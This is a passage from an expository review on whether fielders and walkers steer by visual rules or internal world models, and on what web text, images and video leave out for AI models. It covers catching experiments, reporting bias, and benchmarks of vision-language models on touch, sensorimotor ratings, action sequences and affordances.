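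That line doesn't include gravity, wind or air resistance, so she doesn't need to know about them. She doesn't need the image to climb at a particular rate either. A fielder who starts 5 metres too far back and jogs in at 1.4 metres per second sees the image climb at a steady 37 centimetres per second, and she arrives exactly when the ball does.

The signal is faint at first, though. In the example, the image climbs only about 7 per cent further in the second half-second than in the first for the fielder who is too far forward, and about 5 per cent less for the one who is too far back. Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets argued in 2002 that people perceive optical acceleration too poorly to use Chapman's rule. Zaal, Bongers and colleagues (2012), in *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy*, replied that it is risky to infer what people can do on a field from what they can detect in a laboratory simulation.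 They have a point, because the signal grows quickly. In the fourth half-second the image climbs 26 per cent further than in the third for the fielder who is too far forward, and 16 per cent less for the one who is too far back. The fielder still has a second and a half left, which is enough for a good runner to cover 5 metres unless she has to run backwards.

A ball hit to one side needs something more. One candidate is the constant bearing strategy, which is to keep the compass direction from yourself to the target the same while you close in on it. Sailors know this as a warning, since a nearing ship whose bearing doesn't change is on a collision course. Zhao and Warren, in *Intercepting a moving target* (2017), list dragonflies, fish and bats among the animals that seem to hunt or chase this way. For people on foot, Brett Fajen and William Warren wrote the strategy as an equation for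 turning:

$$\ddot\phi = -b\,\dot\phi + k\,\dot\psi\,(d+1)$$

Here $\phi$ is the direction the person is walking, $\psi$ is the target's bearing and $d$ is its distance in metres. The first term damps turning so the walker doesn't weave from side to side. The second makes her turn with the target whenever its bearing drifts, and turn harder if the target is far away. The constants $b$ and $k$ come from fitting the equation to people's paths.

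The other candidate is the linear optical trajectory, which Michael McBeath and two colleagues proposed in 1995. The fielder runs so that the ball's image travels in a straight line across her view, and this one rule guides both forward and sideways running. Fink, Foo and Warren compared the two candidates in virtual reality by making balls change course in mid-flight. Their results favoured keeping the image climbing steadily, combined with a bearing rule. Wilson and Golonka (2013) point out in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* that neither candidate requires the fielder to predict where the ball will be.

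### Hiding the target

In 2015 Huaiyong Zhao and William Warren reviewed studies of walking, driving, reaching and catching. They concluded that an internal world model is neither necessary nor sufficient for normal performance. Known visual quantities explain much of what people do with their eyes open, and their performance soon gets worse when they lose sight of the scene.

How long people can act accurately without vision depends on the task. In a 1983 experiment, people looked at a target on the ground and then walked to it without being able to see. Up to about 9 metres, they were as accurate as people who walked with vision, but at 12 metres or more their stopping points scattered widely. In a driving simulator, people changed lanes well in normal light. When the view went dark partway through the manoeuvre, they failed to straighten up in the new lane, and they kept failing even when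 the experimenters showed them the result after every attempt. Most drivers have changed lanes thousands of times, which suggests that practice alone does not build an accurate model of how a car responds to the wheel.

Zhao and Warren then tested whether people use an internal model. Ten people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked around a room 12 metres square and tried to intercept a green bar that moved sideways at 0.6, 0.8 or 1 metre per second. After 2.5 seconds the bar seemed to pass behind a translucent screen. Depending on the trial, it then stayed sharp, blurred to one of four degrees or vanished for the remaining 4 seconds or so.

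The blurring matters because different kinds of model predict different errors. If people build an accurate model of the bar's motion while they can see it, blur should hardly affect them. If the model is rougher, errors should grow with blur and then level off once the picture is less reliable than the model. If people keep updating the model from whatever they see, blur should mislead them, but they should do better when the bar vanishes than when it is blurred, because they then rely on the model they formed while the view was good.

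None of this happened. People fell further short of the two faster bars as the blur increased, and furthest, by up to a metre, when the bar vanished. While they could see a trace of the bar, they turned more for a faster one. Once it had gone, they stopped adjusting and continued in a roughly straight line. They intercepted the slowest bar accurately even when it vanished, but by then they had almost finished turning.

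This is strong evidence against a model that runs on for 4 seconds, since few motions are easier to model than a straight line at constant speed. Still, the fastest bar travelled about 4 metres out of sight and the walkers ended up a metre short of it, so they had been heading for a place the bar hadn't yet reached. The on-line account can explain this, because someone who holds the bearing steady is already on a path to the meeting point, and if she keeps walking she will get near it without having worked out where it is.

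The experiment can't rule out that people have an internal model that fades within a fraction of a second unless fresh information keeps it up to date, because such a model predicts the same errors as on-line control. Zhao regards this idea as untestable, and also as pointless, since the reason for having a model is to predict the world when you can't see it. The first objection is fair if nobody specifies how long the model lasts. But even a model that lasted a third of a second could be very useful, because people's nerves and muscles take a fifth of a second to respond.

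The evidence for prediction is better over gaps of about a second. In *Catching What We Can't See*, Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012) had 24 people play a baseball game on a screen, moving a fielder with a mouse and clicking to catch. The program sometimes switched gravity off or doubled it during the ball's descent. Players saw half a second of the altered flight before the ball disappeared for the last 0.75 to 1.25 seconds.

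Players who had not seen the altered balls before behaved as though gravity were normal. With the weightless ball, which flew further and stayed up longer than a normal ball would, they clicked too early and placed the fielder too close in. With the heavy ball, they clicked too late and placed the fielder too far out. Their errors on these balls grew markedly as the gap got longer, while their errors on normal balls barely changed. Players who had watched the altered balls in full about a month earlier did much better with the heavy ones but still clicked too early for the weightless ones.

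So people can fill a gap in what they see, partly with an expectation about how things fall. This expectation seems fairly specific. In *Humans Can Track But Fail to Predict Accelerating Objects* (2022), people watched a disk that sped up or slowed down along a horizontal line before it went out of sight. Their eyes could follow the acceleration, but they failed to allow for it when they tried to hit the disk as it reappeared. A general-purpose simulator of moving objects should have handled sideways acceleration as well as falling. The reason may be that people have a lifetime of practice with falling objects and very little with disks that accelerate sideways.

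Bosco and colleagues also found that when the ball stayed visible, players mixed feedback with prediction. They were cautious about extending this to a real game, because their ball moved across the screen and never loomed towards the player, and nobody had to run. An advocate of on-line control could add that the theory is only that people don't normally need a model when they can see, so it doesn't cover what they do when they can't.

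### A fielder who allows for gravity

A better test would keep the ball in plain view in a situation where the two accounts still predict different running. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, created one by changing gravity slightly. Chapman's rule doesn't use gravity, but a fielder who predicts the landing has to assume a value for it.

Their predictive fielder starts from three pieces of knowledge: the strength of gravity, the width of the ball $s$, and what she can see. The angle $\theta$ that the ball takes up at her eye gives its distance, which is about $s/\theta$. Multiply that by $\dot\gamma$, the rate at which the ball rises in her view at launch, and you have its upward speed. Something thrown upwards comes back down after twice its upward speed divided by $g$, so the time left is

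$$T_c = \frac{2s\,\dot\gamma}{g\,\theta}$$

For a football 22 centimetres wide launched like the ball in the table, $\theta$ is 0.0052 radians and $\dot\gamma$ is 0.41 radians per second, which gives the correct 3.5 seconds. Similar formulas give the landing place. The fielder then runs at the speed that would get her there in the time left, and recalculates as she goes. At launch the results are exact wherever she stands. Later they are exact only if she is in the right place, so errors arise as she moves.

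To test this, Aguado and López-Moliner tracked 12 people in virtual reality, excluding one from the analysis because the eye-tracking data were too noisy. Each person completed 900 trials. A ball set off from 40 metres away and came down 3 metres in front of, behind or to the side of where the person had been standing. Gravity and ball size were each normal, 10 per cent below normal or 10 per cent above. The ball was invisible for the last tenth of its flight, and people pressed a button when they thought it had come back to eye height.

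Gravity changed the paths people took, even while they could still see the ball. With stronger gravity, paths towards a ball that landed in front bowed outwards more, and paths towards one that landed behind curved less. A simulated fielder that followed the steady-climb and bearing rules also ran curved paths, but changes in gravity affected its forward and backward paths symmetrically, unlike people's. Adding adjustable settings to that fielder didn't improve the match. The predictive fielder matched the pattern if it used a weighted average of Earth's gravity (0.192) and the simulation's gravity (0.808).

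People based their estimate of gravity about four-fifths on what they saw and one-fifth on Earth's usual value. When gravity was 10 per cent too strong, a fielder with these weights would overestimate a 3.5-second flight by only 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.35 if she relied on Earth's value alone. The ball's size had little or no effect on the running. Gravity and ball size both affected the button presses, for which people seemed to give prior knowledge about half the weight. That makes sense, because they could no longer see the ball when they pressed the button.

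The study is careful, and the mismatch with the steady-climb rule is the best evidence so far that fielders use more than optical rules of that kind while the ball is in view. But it tested only eleven people, who ran 3 metres, and the ball had no air resistance. The predictive model beat two on-line rules as the researchers implemented them, but the study didn't test others. Under normal gravity, the model's paths are almost indistinguishable from those the steady-climb rule produces, so the finding doesn't overturn the earlier virtual-reality study that favoured that rule.

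A fielder's reliance on gravity is a smaller problem for Gibson's followers than it seems, since Gibson himself treated gravity as a basic reference for animals. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that gravity limits what the light reaching the eye could indicate, without the brain having to represent gravity or infer anything about it. They add that the fielder could scale the landing distance to her own body, as with affordances. Ten years earlier, Zhao's thesis had classed a fixed constant such as gravitational acceleration as a calibration rather than an internal model.

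People don't seem to have a textbook model of flight that they can consult. Expert baseball players watched balls fly towards them for 4 seconds and judged when each ball reached its highest point. They chose a moment 0.33 seconds before arrival, when the ball had been falling for 1.66 seconds. Aguado and López-Moliner (2021), in *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, take this to mean that players confuse the peak of the flight with the moment when they are looking up most steeply. They therefore reject the idea of a full three-dimensional replica of the world, and propose that a few well-learned constants are enough to turn visual angles into useful predictions.

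### Getting the rule out of a planner

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) simulates how a fielder would run if she planned as well as human eyes and legs allow. The simulated fielder never sees the true state of the world and has to act on a belief about it.

The simulated fielder keeps a running estimate of her own and the ball's position and velocity, and of how uncertain that estimate is. She uses model predictive control, replanning at every step to end up close to the ball and sure of where it is, with no more effort than necessary. She also decides where to look, and she sees the ball less clearly the further it is from the centre of her gaze. She runs more slowly backwards than forwards. The researchers fitted her forward running to Usain Bolt's sprint data and her backward running to backward-sprinting records.

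The simulated catcher first faced an ordinary fly ball that travelled 15 metres in 3 seconds and landed about 6 metres from the catcher's starting position. The catcher ran a curved path, as people do, and kept watching the ball. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose at a steady rate, its bearing stayed constant to within 5 degrees, and its image travelled in very nearly a straight line. All the main proposed rules for catching held about as precisely as they do for people. *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) stresses that nobody had built these rules into the model, and that the simulated catcher neither measured nor represented any of the angles.

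She then faced a ball that would land well behind her, too far away to reach by running backwards. She turned away from it, sprinted, and turned round again when she was close enough. None of the rules held. While her back was turned, she could rely only on her prediction, and her uncertainty about the ball grew until she looked again.

The researchers also varied the player's reaction time and how unpredictable the ball's flight was. With slow reactions and a predictable ball, she ran straight for the landing point. With an unpredictable ball, she kept turning back to look. A baseball fielder has about 3 seconds to catch a ball, so a 200-millisecond delay doesn't matter much. The catcher behind the plate has a fraction of a second and has to start moving based on a prediction.

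This was a simulation, with no new measurements of people. It shows that evidence for the rules isn't evidence against an internal model. If a fielder's run keeps the ball's image climbing steadily, she may be following Chapman's rule or planning under uncertainty, and the path will look the same. Equally, if the rule is what an ideal planner would do whenever the ball stays in view, a fielder who has learned it gets nearly all the benefit of planning without planning.

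### Delay and noise

Fielders respond to what they see after a delay. If the delay is 200 milliseconds, the ball in the earlier example moves 2.4 metres horizontally before the fielder responds. Several simulations have modelled a steady-climb fielder with human delays and limits on acceleration. In a 2021 review, Aguado and López-Moliner report that the results don't match real catches, and infer that people need at least a small amount of prediction to make up for the delay.

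Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, make a similar case for walking. They simulated one walker who follows the bearing equation and another who keeps a belief about the target and plans the most efficient way to meet it. With little noise and no delay, either walker could be adjusted to reproduce the other's average path closely. They then added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds and realistic noise in seeing and moving, and counted a trial as a success if the walker ended up within 75 centimetres of the target. The planner succeeded at least three-quarters of the time in every condition. The bearing walker's success rate fell with even a slight increase in noise, and fell faster with the longer delay. Because people intercept targets reliably, Straub and Rothkopf conclude that people have some form of internal model.

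The conclusion depends on how the simulation limits the bearing walker. The planner knows the length of her own delay and corrects for it, and she combines each new glimpse with everything she has seen so far. The bearing walker responds to each noisy glimpse as it arrives and then forgets it. Few people who study real nervous systems would defend such a pure form of on-line control, since even tau requires a brief memory. A bearing walker who averaged over the last few glimpses would cope better with noise, although the averaging would add to her delay, and she might still lose to the planner. The simulation shows that she needs some internal state, but a short memory for the bearing is much less than a model that predicts where the target will go.

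Recent experiments tend to find that people do some of both. Treviño, Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception*, report that people shift between anticipating a target and reacting to it within a single trial, depending on the target's speed. They anticipated less when the target was out of sight. This fits poorly with the idea that prediction takes over when vision fails, and suggests that people's predictions depend on a steady supply of fresh information.

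### What can behaviour reveal?

A fielder's path alone can't show whether they steer by what they see or by an internal model, and neither can several other kinds of evidence that researchers once thought decisive. Fink, Foo and Warren found that fielders changed course when a ball swerved in mid-air, and took this to support on-line control. Aguado and López-Moliner object that anyone who predicts the ball's flight would also update the prediction. Where people look doesn't settle the question either. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014) tested the claim that real fielders such as Willie Mays glance at the ball, run to where it will land and wait there. Fielders generally do keep watching the ball, which counts against that claim, but Belousov and colleagues' planner also kept watching, because doing so reduced its uncertainty.

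Three kinds of test are better at showing whether people steer by sight or by an internal model. One is to change something that only a person who predicts would rely on, such as gravity. Another is to measure how a person's path varies from trial to trial, since walkers with the same average path may vary differently. The third is to put people in situations where the visual steering rule doesn't apply.

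Chapman's rule tells a fielder how to run for a ball, but not whether she can catch it. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people don't judge this by whether they can steady the ball's image at full speed, as an extension of the rule might suggest. In related experiments, people could tell without running flat out or steadying the image. They must be using some other information, possibly a rough prediction.

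According to Rothkopf and Hayhoe, walkers on rocky terrain look about a second and a half ahead and choose flatter routes over the next five steps or so. They will take a longer way round to avoid a climb, and how far they will go depends on the length of their legs. This planning goes well beyond steering by one optical variable. But the rocks are in plain view and don't move, so the walker only needs to know her own body and how it uses energy, and she can see the rest.

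Rothkopf and Hayhoe want to work backwards from a person's movements to the beliefs, costs and uncertainties that would make those movements her best choice. The method has recovered people's mistaken beliefs in a simple tracking task, though nobody has yet applied it to long stretches of natural activity. It can also only identify what a person acts *as if* she believes, and someone who had learned a good rule by practice could act as if she held many beliefs that she doesn't.

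The case against web data starts from the claim that skilled action relies largely on current information, and that claim holds up fairly well. People who lose sight of a moving target for several seconds do badly, and even in the experiment that most supports prediction, participants took most of their estimate of gravity from the scene. But people also use short-term prediction and some knowledge of how things fall. Whether this amounts to a world model depends on how strictly the term is defined. The simulated planner who turns her back on the ball has one in the strict sense, while a fielder who combines a value for gravity with a few visual angles has something much narrower.

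Real outfielders do turn their backs on the ball. The physicist Peter Brancazio wrote in 1985 that the best of them can run to the landing point without looking, then turn and wait. Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest testing the theories against each other with balls hit over the fielder's head, because the planner then alternates between looking where she is going and looking at the ball, which the optical rules don't predict. If people do the same, and still arrive in the right place after losing sight of the ball for a second or more, that will be hard to explain unless they are predicting where the ball is going.

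## What do text and images from the web leave out?

If the fielder makes her catch in a game that people care about, reporters will write that she caught the ball and what the score was, and a photographer may photograph the ball entering her glove. Neither the articles nor the picture will show how steadily the ball's image climbed, when she sped up, or how long she looked away. People write and take pictures for other people, who have similar bodies and can fill in the rest.

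A model has no body through which to learn what text and images leave out, so it matters why something is missing. If people don't bother to mention a fact, a model may be able to infer it from what they do mention. If text and images can't record it, the model needs another source.

### What goes without saying

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". The United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often.

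Writers leave out what their readers already know and include what will interest them. Gordon and Van Durme add that some knowledge is rarely written down because people have it before they can talk, either innately or from handling things. Robots need this kind of knowledge, such as that you can't grab something out of reach and that a solid object keeps its shape.

Text often implies facts that people seldom state. People rarely write that dropped glasses tend to break, but they do write "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", and the second "but" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. A model that learns to predict sentences like these may also learn the unstated facts.

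Captions have similar gaps. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) that someone who posts a photograph of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people. They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with their captions, for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1 per cent of the captions describe where one thing is in relation to another, while 3.2 per cent contain the word "black".

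Models that learned only from such pairs did badly. Versions of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, scored 26 to 31 per cent when given a picture of two household objects and a choice between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". Guessing would give 25 per cent. The larger versions did no better than the smaller ones. But other kinds of model did much better than the paper's title suggests. Qwen2-VL, with only seven billion parameters, scored 98 per cent on the same pictures, and so did Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their developers haven't published the training data, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Negation was harder. OpenAI's o1 did best with 65 per cent, while people got everything right. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

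The researchers also asked people to caption 100 photographs. With the instructions from an older caption collection, two captions contained a negation and two said something about before or after. When the instructions asked for such things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. People can see these facts and will write them down if asked, so this gap should be fairly easy to fill.

### What no camera records

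Photographs also leave things out, because people choose what to photograph and when. Web photos of birthday parties usually show the cake with its candles lit, and seldom the dirty plates afterwards. In most photos, the subject is near the middle of the frame, in focus and upright. A robot looking for a cup has to choose where to point its own camera, and the cup may be half hidden behind a kettle.

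People also tend to hold cameras at about eye height, and a model could come to rely on this. A picture of a step on level ground gives the step's height as a fraction of the camera's height. A model trained on millions of pictures taken from about 1.6 metres could learn to convert that fraction into centimetres as if every camera were at that height. If the camera were then put on a mast 2.25 metres high, the model would estimate a 70-centimetre step at about 50 centimetres.

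A still photograph also has only one viewpoint, so its viewer is like someone looking into the distorted room with one eye and a motionless head. Video restores optic flow, but it doesn't record how hard the hand pressed, how the joints were bent, or which camera movements the person intended. How much a model can learn from watching video is a large, separate question.

In *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) measured how the lack of touch limits vision-language models. They filmed five people handling everyday objects, using a head-mounted camera and a glove that recorded pressure across the right hand. They then asked four models to compare pairs of clips, for example to judge which of two bottles held more liquid. Some of the bottles were transparent and others opaque. The models got 66 per cent of the comparisons right when the answer was visible, but only 50 per cent, the same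 as guessing, when touch alone could reveal it. In those touch-only comparisons, three of the four models mostly picked whichever clip came second. The four included Claude Opus 5, which the researchers tested in October 2026.

Zeng and colleagues then wrote out the glove's readings as a line of text with 34 numbers, including peak force and contact area. With this text and no video, the untrained models got 69 per cent of the hidden comparisons right. So a model that has never touched anything can make some use of a description of touch. But the text didn't help with questions about a single clip, such as how tightly somebody had screwed on a cap. The models seem able to predict that a heavier bottle presses harder on the hand, but not how much pressure a full bottle produces.

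Practice supplied part of that missing scale. The researchers trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on clips from four of the people and tested it on the fifth. It answered 67 per cent of the hidden single-clip questions correctly with video and touch, and 63 per cent with video alone. Guessing would give 48 per cent. Video helped with supposedly invisible properties because it contained indirect cues, such as the thickness of a stretched bundle of elastic bands. Some of these cues are lawful and would work anywhere. Others may be accidents of the objects used, which would make them shortcuts in the bad sense.

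### Do language models know what things feel like?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about smells, textures and movements, but they have not experienced any of them. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues tested how much models learn from such text. They used 4,442 concepts, including "flower" and "justice", that thousands of people had already rated in two earlier projects. Seven of the ratings were not directly tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a thing by smell, and five were about acting with parts of the body, such as the hand and arm or the torso.

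Four models from 2023 gave their own ratings. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images. ChatGPT replied that it had no body and couldn't answer the questions about sensing and moving, so the researchers instead asked how human beings experience each thing.

People don't agree perfectly with each other about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between two people as the standard. They then looked for evidence that a model agreed with people less well than that. The table shows how often they found none:

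| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Agreement was lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones and minimal for motor features, although a second analysis found Google's models about equally weak on sensory and motor features. In *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, Hollander (2025) gave models the same sensory and motor rating task and also concluded that they perform poorly.

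Only GPT-4 succeeded on any sensory or motor features, and it matched people on sight, touch, and actions of the hand and arm. Training on images may be the reason. The more closely a feature was tied to sight in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the improvement. It explained 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM 2. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too. GPT-4 also improved on touch, though it had no more access to touch than GPT-3.5 did. In people's ratings, touch goes with sight, presumably because you can usually touch what you can see.

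Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor motor scores. People may seldom describe their movements, which would make this another case of reporting bias, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. Their results fit both explanations. People who have been blind from birth think about colours much as sighted people do, so talk can convey a good deal about a sense someone lacks.

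These scores are also limited to measuring how well a model can report what people typically experience, which is different from having a skill. A person can give "juggling" a very high rating for use of the hands without being able to juggle, and a model could give perfect ratings without knowing how hard to grip an egg.

### Rules about symbols and the Othello dispute

In an essay for The Gradient, Spiegel doubts that even the successes of language models show an understanding of the world. His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple." It is grammatical, but people reject it because they know how big fridges are. A system with no knowledge of size could also reject it if its grammar put "the fridge" and "the apple" in separate categories and allowed only apples to be in fridges. The system would need a special rule for every such case, but Spiegel thinks a model with a huge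 amount of text can learn these rules. He conjectures that language models do this, relying on very abstract rules about symbols.

The main experiment on the other side uses Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip any opposing discs that they trap in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move in lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They then trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the network's internal activity. From this activity, the probes identified with few errors which squares were empty and which player's disc was on each of the others. The network had apparently learned to track the board because this helped it predict moves.

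Spiegel objects that the network also learned rules that are not always true, such as the rule about B4 and A4 described earlier. The best reply is that the network uses the board position it has worked out to predict moves. When Li and colleagues altered its internal activity so that the probes read a different position, its predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The rule about B4 also counts against a world model less than Spiegel suggests, because it is used to infer a fact about the board, that a certain square is empty. A network that worked out the whole position from many such rules, most of them nearly right, would still have a model of the game, though an imperfect one.

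His better objection is that a list of Othello moves determines the position. You can play the game with pen and paper, but you can't sweep a floor or do the dishes that way, and he sees no reason to think that a description in words could determine the physical world. This seems right, and it limits what the experiment can prove. OthelloGPT shows that a network trained to predict symbols can recover the state behind them when the symbols determine that state. Web text does determine many things. Shops list the dimensions of the fridges they sell, for example, so a model hardly needs a special grammar to rule out a fridge inside an apple. But web text contains very little about how a ripe peach gives when you press it with your thumb.

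A model may also fail to use knowledge it has. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models everyday problems with an unstated physical requirement. The title refers to one such requirement, that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. The models often went straight to calculating with the numbers given and overlooked the requirement, and they did worse when there were more distracting numbers. When the researchers removed the original framing of the task, the models could often produce the relevant fact. Training on more text wouldn't obviously fix this, since the models already have the knowledge.

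### Putting a robot's pictures in order

Vision-language models use images as well as text, and *ENACT*, a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests whether they can follow what happens when a body acts. It uses 29 household activities that a robot carried out in a simulator, with pictures from the robot's own viewpoint. In the forward task, a model gets the first picture and a list of actions in the right order, and must put the later pictures in order. In the inverse task, it gets the pictures in order and must put the actions in order. An "action" here is a change in the scene, such as the fridge opening or the right hand taking hold of a drill.

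There are 8,972 questions, with sequences of three to ten pictures. The table gives the percentage of neighbouring steps that came out right:

| | Forward, 3 pictures | Forward, 10 pictures | Inverse, 3 pictures | Inverse, 10 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 47 | 86 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 37 | 88 | 57 |
| People | 94 | 95 | 92 | 96 |

The models did nearly as well as people on short sequences but much worse on long ones. When GPT-5 got a single change wrong, it had usually missed a change or reported one that hadn't happened. These mistakes made up 81 per cent of its errors on the forward task and nearly 84 per cent on the inverse task. Wang and colleagues also made 960 questions from real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace, and the one model they tested on them, InternVL3.5, scored about the same as in the simulator.

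ENACT takes the better results on the inverse task to mean that models are stronger at reasoning about the past in words than at picturing the future. That may be so, but the inverse task is much easier than the inverse dynamics a robot needs. It requires a model to recognise that the hand has grasped the drill, whereas a robot needs the motor commands that would make its hand do so. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, similarly complain that developers often do the hard part for a system by giving it inputs that another ability would normally have to supply, such as a scene already divided into objects. ENACT does some of this by listing the actions in words.

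Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models are biased towards a human body. They retested GPT-5 mini after moving the robot's camera from its normal height of 1.75 metres. Raising it by half a metre cut accuracy by 13 percentage points on the forward task and by 6 points on the inverse task, though the smaller drop could have been chance. Lowering it by 25 centimetres, which keeps it within the range of human heights, made no significant difference. Much wider views and a fisheye lens made the model significantly worse on both tasks. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell by more than 5 points in the same situations, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

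This would be expected if the models had adapted to pictures taken by people, but there are other explanations. Each picture was only 512 pixels across, so a wide lens made every object smaller and harder to make out. People might do worse with a fisheye view too. The test with a raised camera is more convincing because it doesn't distort the picture, but it has only 150 questions for each task.

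The models also favoured the right hand. On the forward task, GPT-5 mini attributed 9.4 per cent of left-hand actions to the right hand, and 4.7 per cent of right-hand actions to the left. About 89 per cent of people are right-handed, so this bias probably comes from the training data. The robot's appearance made no difference, even when the researchers gave it skin-coloured arms or changed its colour in every picture. These biases seem modest, and a developer could reduce them by adding pictures from other heights and lenses.

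All of these models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A newer test suggests that some of the difficulty remains. *ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) kept the picture the same and changed the task. Nine recent models did up to 44.5 percentage points worse when they had to give the coordinates of the odd items in a particular region than when they had to count odd items. People scored 98.8 per cent. The models acted only by writing down coordinates, and the extra conditions may make the instructions harder to follow. But a model that can count the items has presumably seen them, so a drop that large suggests that seeing a thing isn't always enough for a model to say where to reach.

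### Can models see what things are good for?

Affordances should be especially hard to learn from web data, because they depend on the body of whoever is acting. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models that take both images and text on 2,000 questions about pictures of objects. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, got 18 per cent right, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing and between 81 and 85 per cent for people.

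The gap between models and people on A4Bench is real, but the benchmark exaggerates it. The question writers revised each question until a model got it wrong, which selected for things models can't do. Several options could be correct, the models weren't told how many, and an answer counted only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones. Many questions also have little to do with Gibson's idea of affordances. One sample question, with options about finding directions, measuring time and drawing circles, tests whether the model knows what an instrument is for. The questions closest to Gibson's idea are about differences between individuals, such as whether a pushchair offers a seat to an adult as well as an infant. On those, the best model scored 12 per cent and people scored 76 to 82 per cent.

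Models do much better on simpler questions. In June 2026 Siva, Bhatt and colleagues, in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, asked whether the object in a picture was, for example, movable, liftable or able to support something. GPT-5.4 gave the right yes-or-no answer 79 to 85 per cent of the time across four sets of questions. That is respectable, but BLIP, a much weaker model, got 71 per cent on one of the sets, so an uneven split between yes and no among the right answers may have helped.

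Speed was a bigger problem. GPT-5.4 needed about 2.6 seconds for each judgement, which is far too long for a hand that has to respond to a slipping cup. Siva and colleagues built a faster system out of CLIP. They took CLIP's internal codes for a word such as "movable" and for its opposite, and classified each picture by which of the two its own code was nearer to. Without further training, CLIP was right 48 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of object. After training on a small set of labelled pictures, it was right 94 per cent of the time on those kinds and 86 per cent on kinds that weren't in that set. Each judgement took 22 milliseconds. Accuracy was only about 60 per cent on affordances that were missing from the training. In a separate test, though, 16 labelled examples of a new affordance raised accuracy from about 70 to over 92 per cent.

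The fast system gives some support to both camps. It is a short route from a picture to a judgement about action, which the embodied camp says web-trained models lack, and building it took extra training. But that training was small, and the network had already learned almost everything else from captioned web images. The system's only input is the picture, which is an odd limitation for a theory of affordances. It can judge that a crate is liftable, but it cannot take account of which robot will lift it.

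## Can a world model be learned by watching without acting?

Video shows how things move, which text and photographs mostly don't, and the web holds an enormous amount of it. But a viewer can't affect what happens on the screen. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment with kittens that tested whether this matters.

Held and Hein (1963) raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a cylinder with striped walls and a carousel in the middle. One kitten of each pair walked around in a harness at one end of a bar, while the other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end. A mechanism passed the walker's movements on to the rider, so the two saw much the same thing, but only the walker's view changed because of its own steps.

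Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table. Walkers stretched out their paws before reaching it, as normal kittens do, but riders didn't. Riders also didn't blink when something came towards their faces. On the "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one half and a deep drop under the other, walkers kept to the shallow side, while riders seemed not to tell the two apart. The riders' eyes worked, since their pupils reacted to light and their eyes could follow a moving object. After two days of running around a lit room, the riders passed the paw and cliff tests.

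These tests measured whether a kitten could use sight to control its own body. A rider might have learned a good deal about how a striped wall moves across its view and still not know how to move its paws in response, so the result bears more on inverse dynamics than on forecasting. The riders' quick recovery is hard to interpret, because riding may have taught them most of what they needed, or the skills may be largely inborn and need only a little movement to develop.

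Other researchers had trouble repeating the experiment. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders weren't paying attention. They let some passive kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side from the deep one without walking. Kittens that got similar light but had less reason to look around didn't learn this.

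Held and Hein had run a follow-up in 1970 in which a kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later passed the tests with the walking eye and failed them with the riding eye. This rules out general timidity in the riders, but not Walk's explanation, because the kitten could have paid less attention while riding. Another follow-up found that kittens that had ridden first took longer to learn to stretch out their paws than kittens that had always walked. Riding may have taught them that their actions didn't affect what they saw, which a video model can't learn because it doesn't act.

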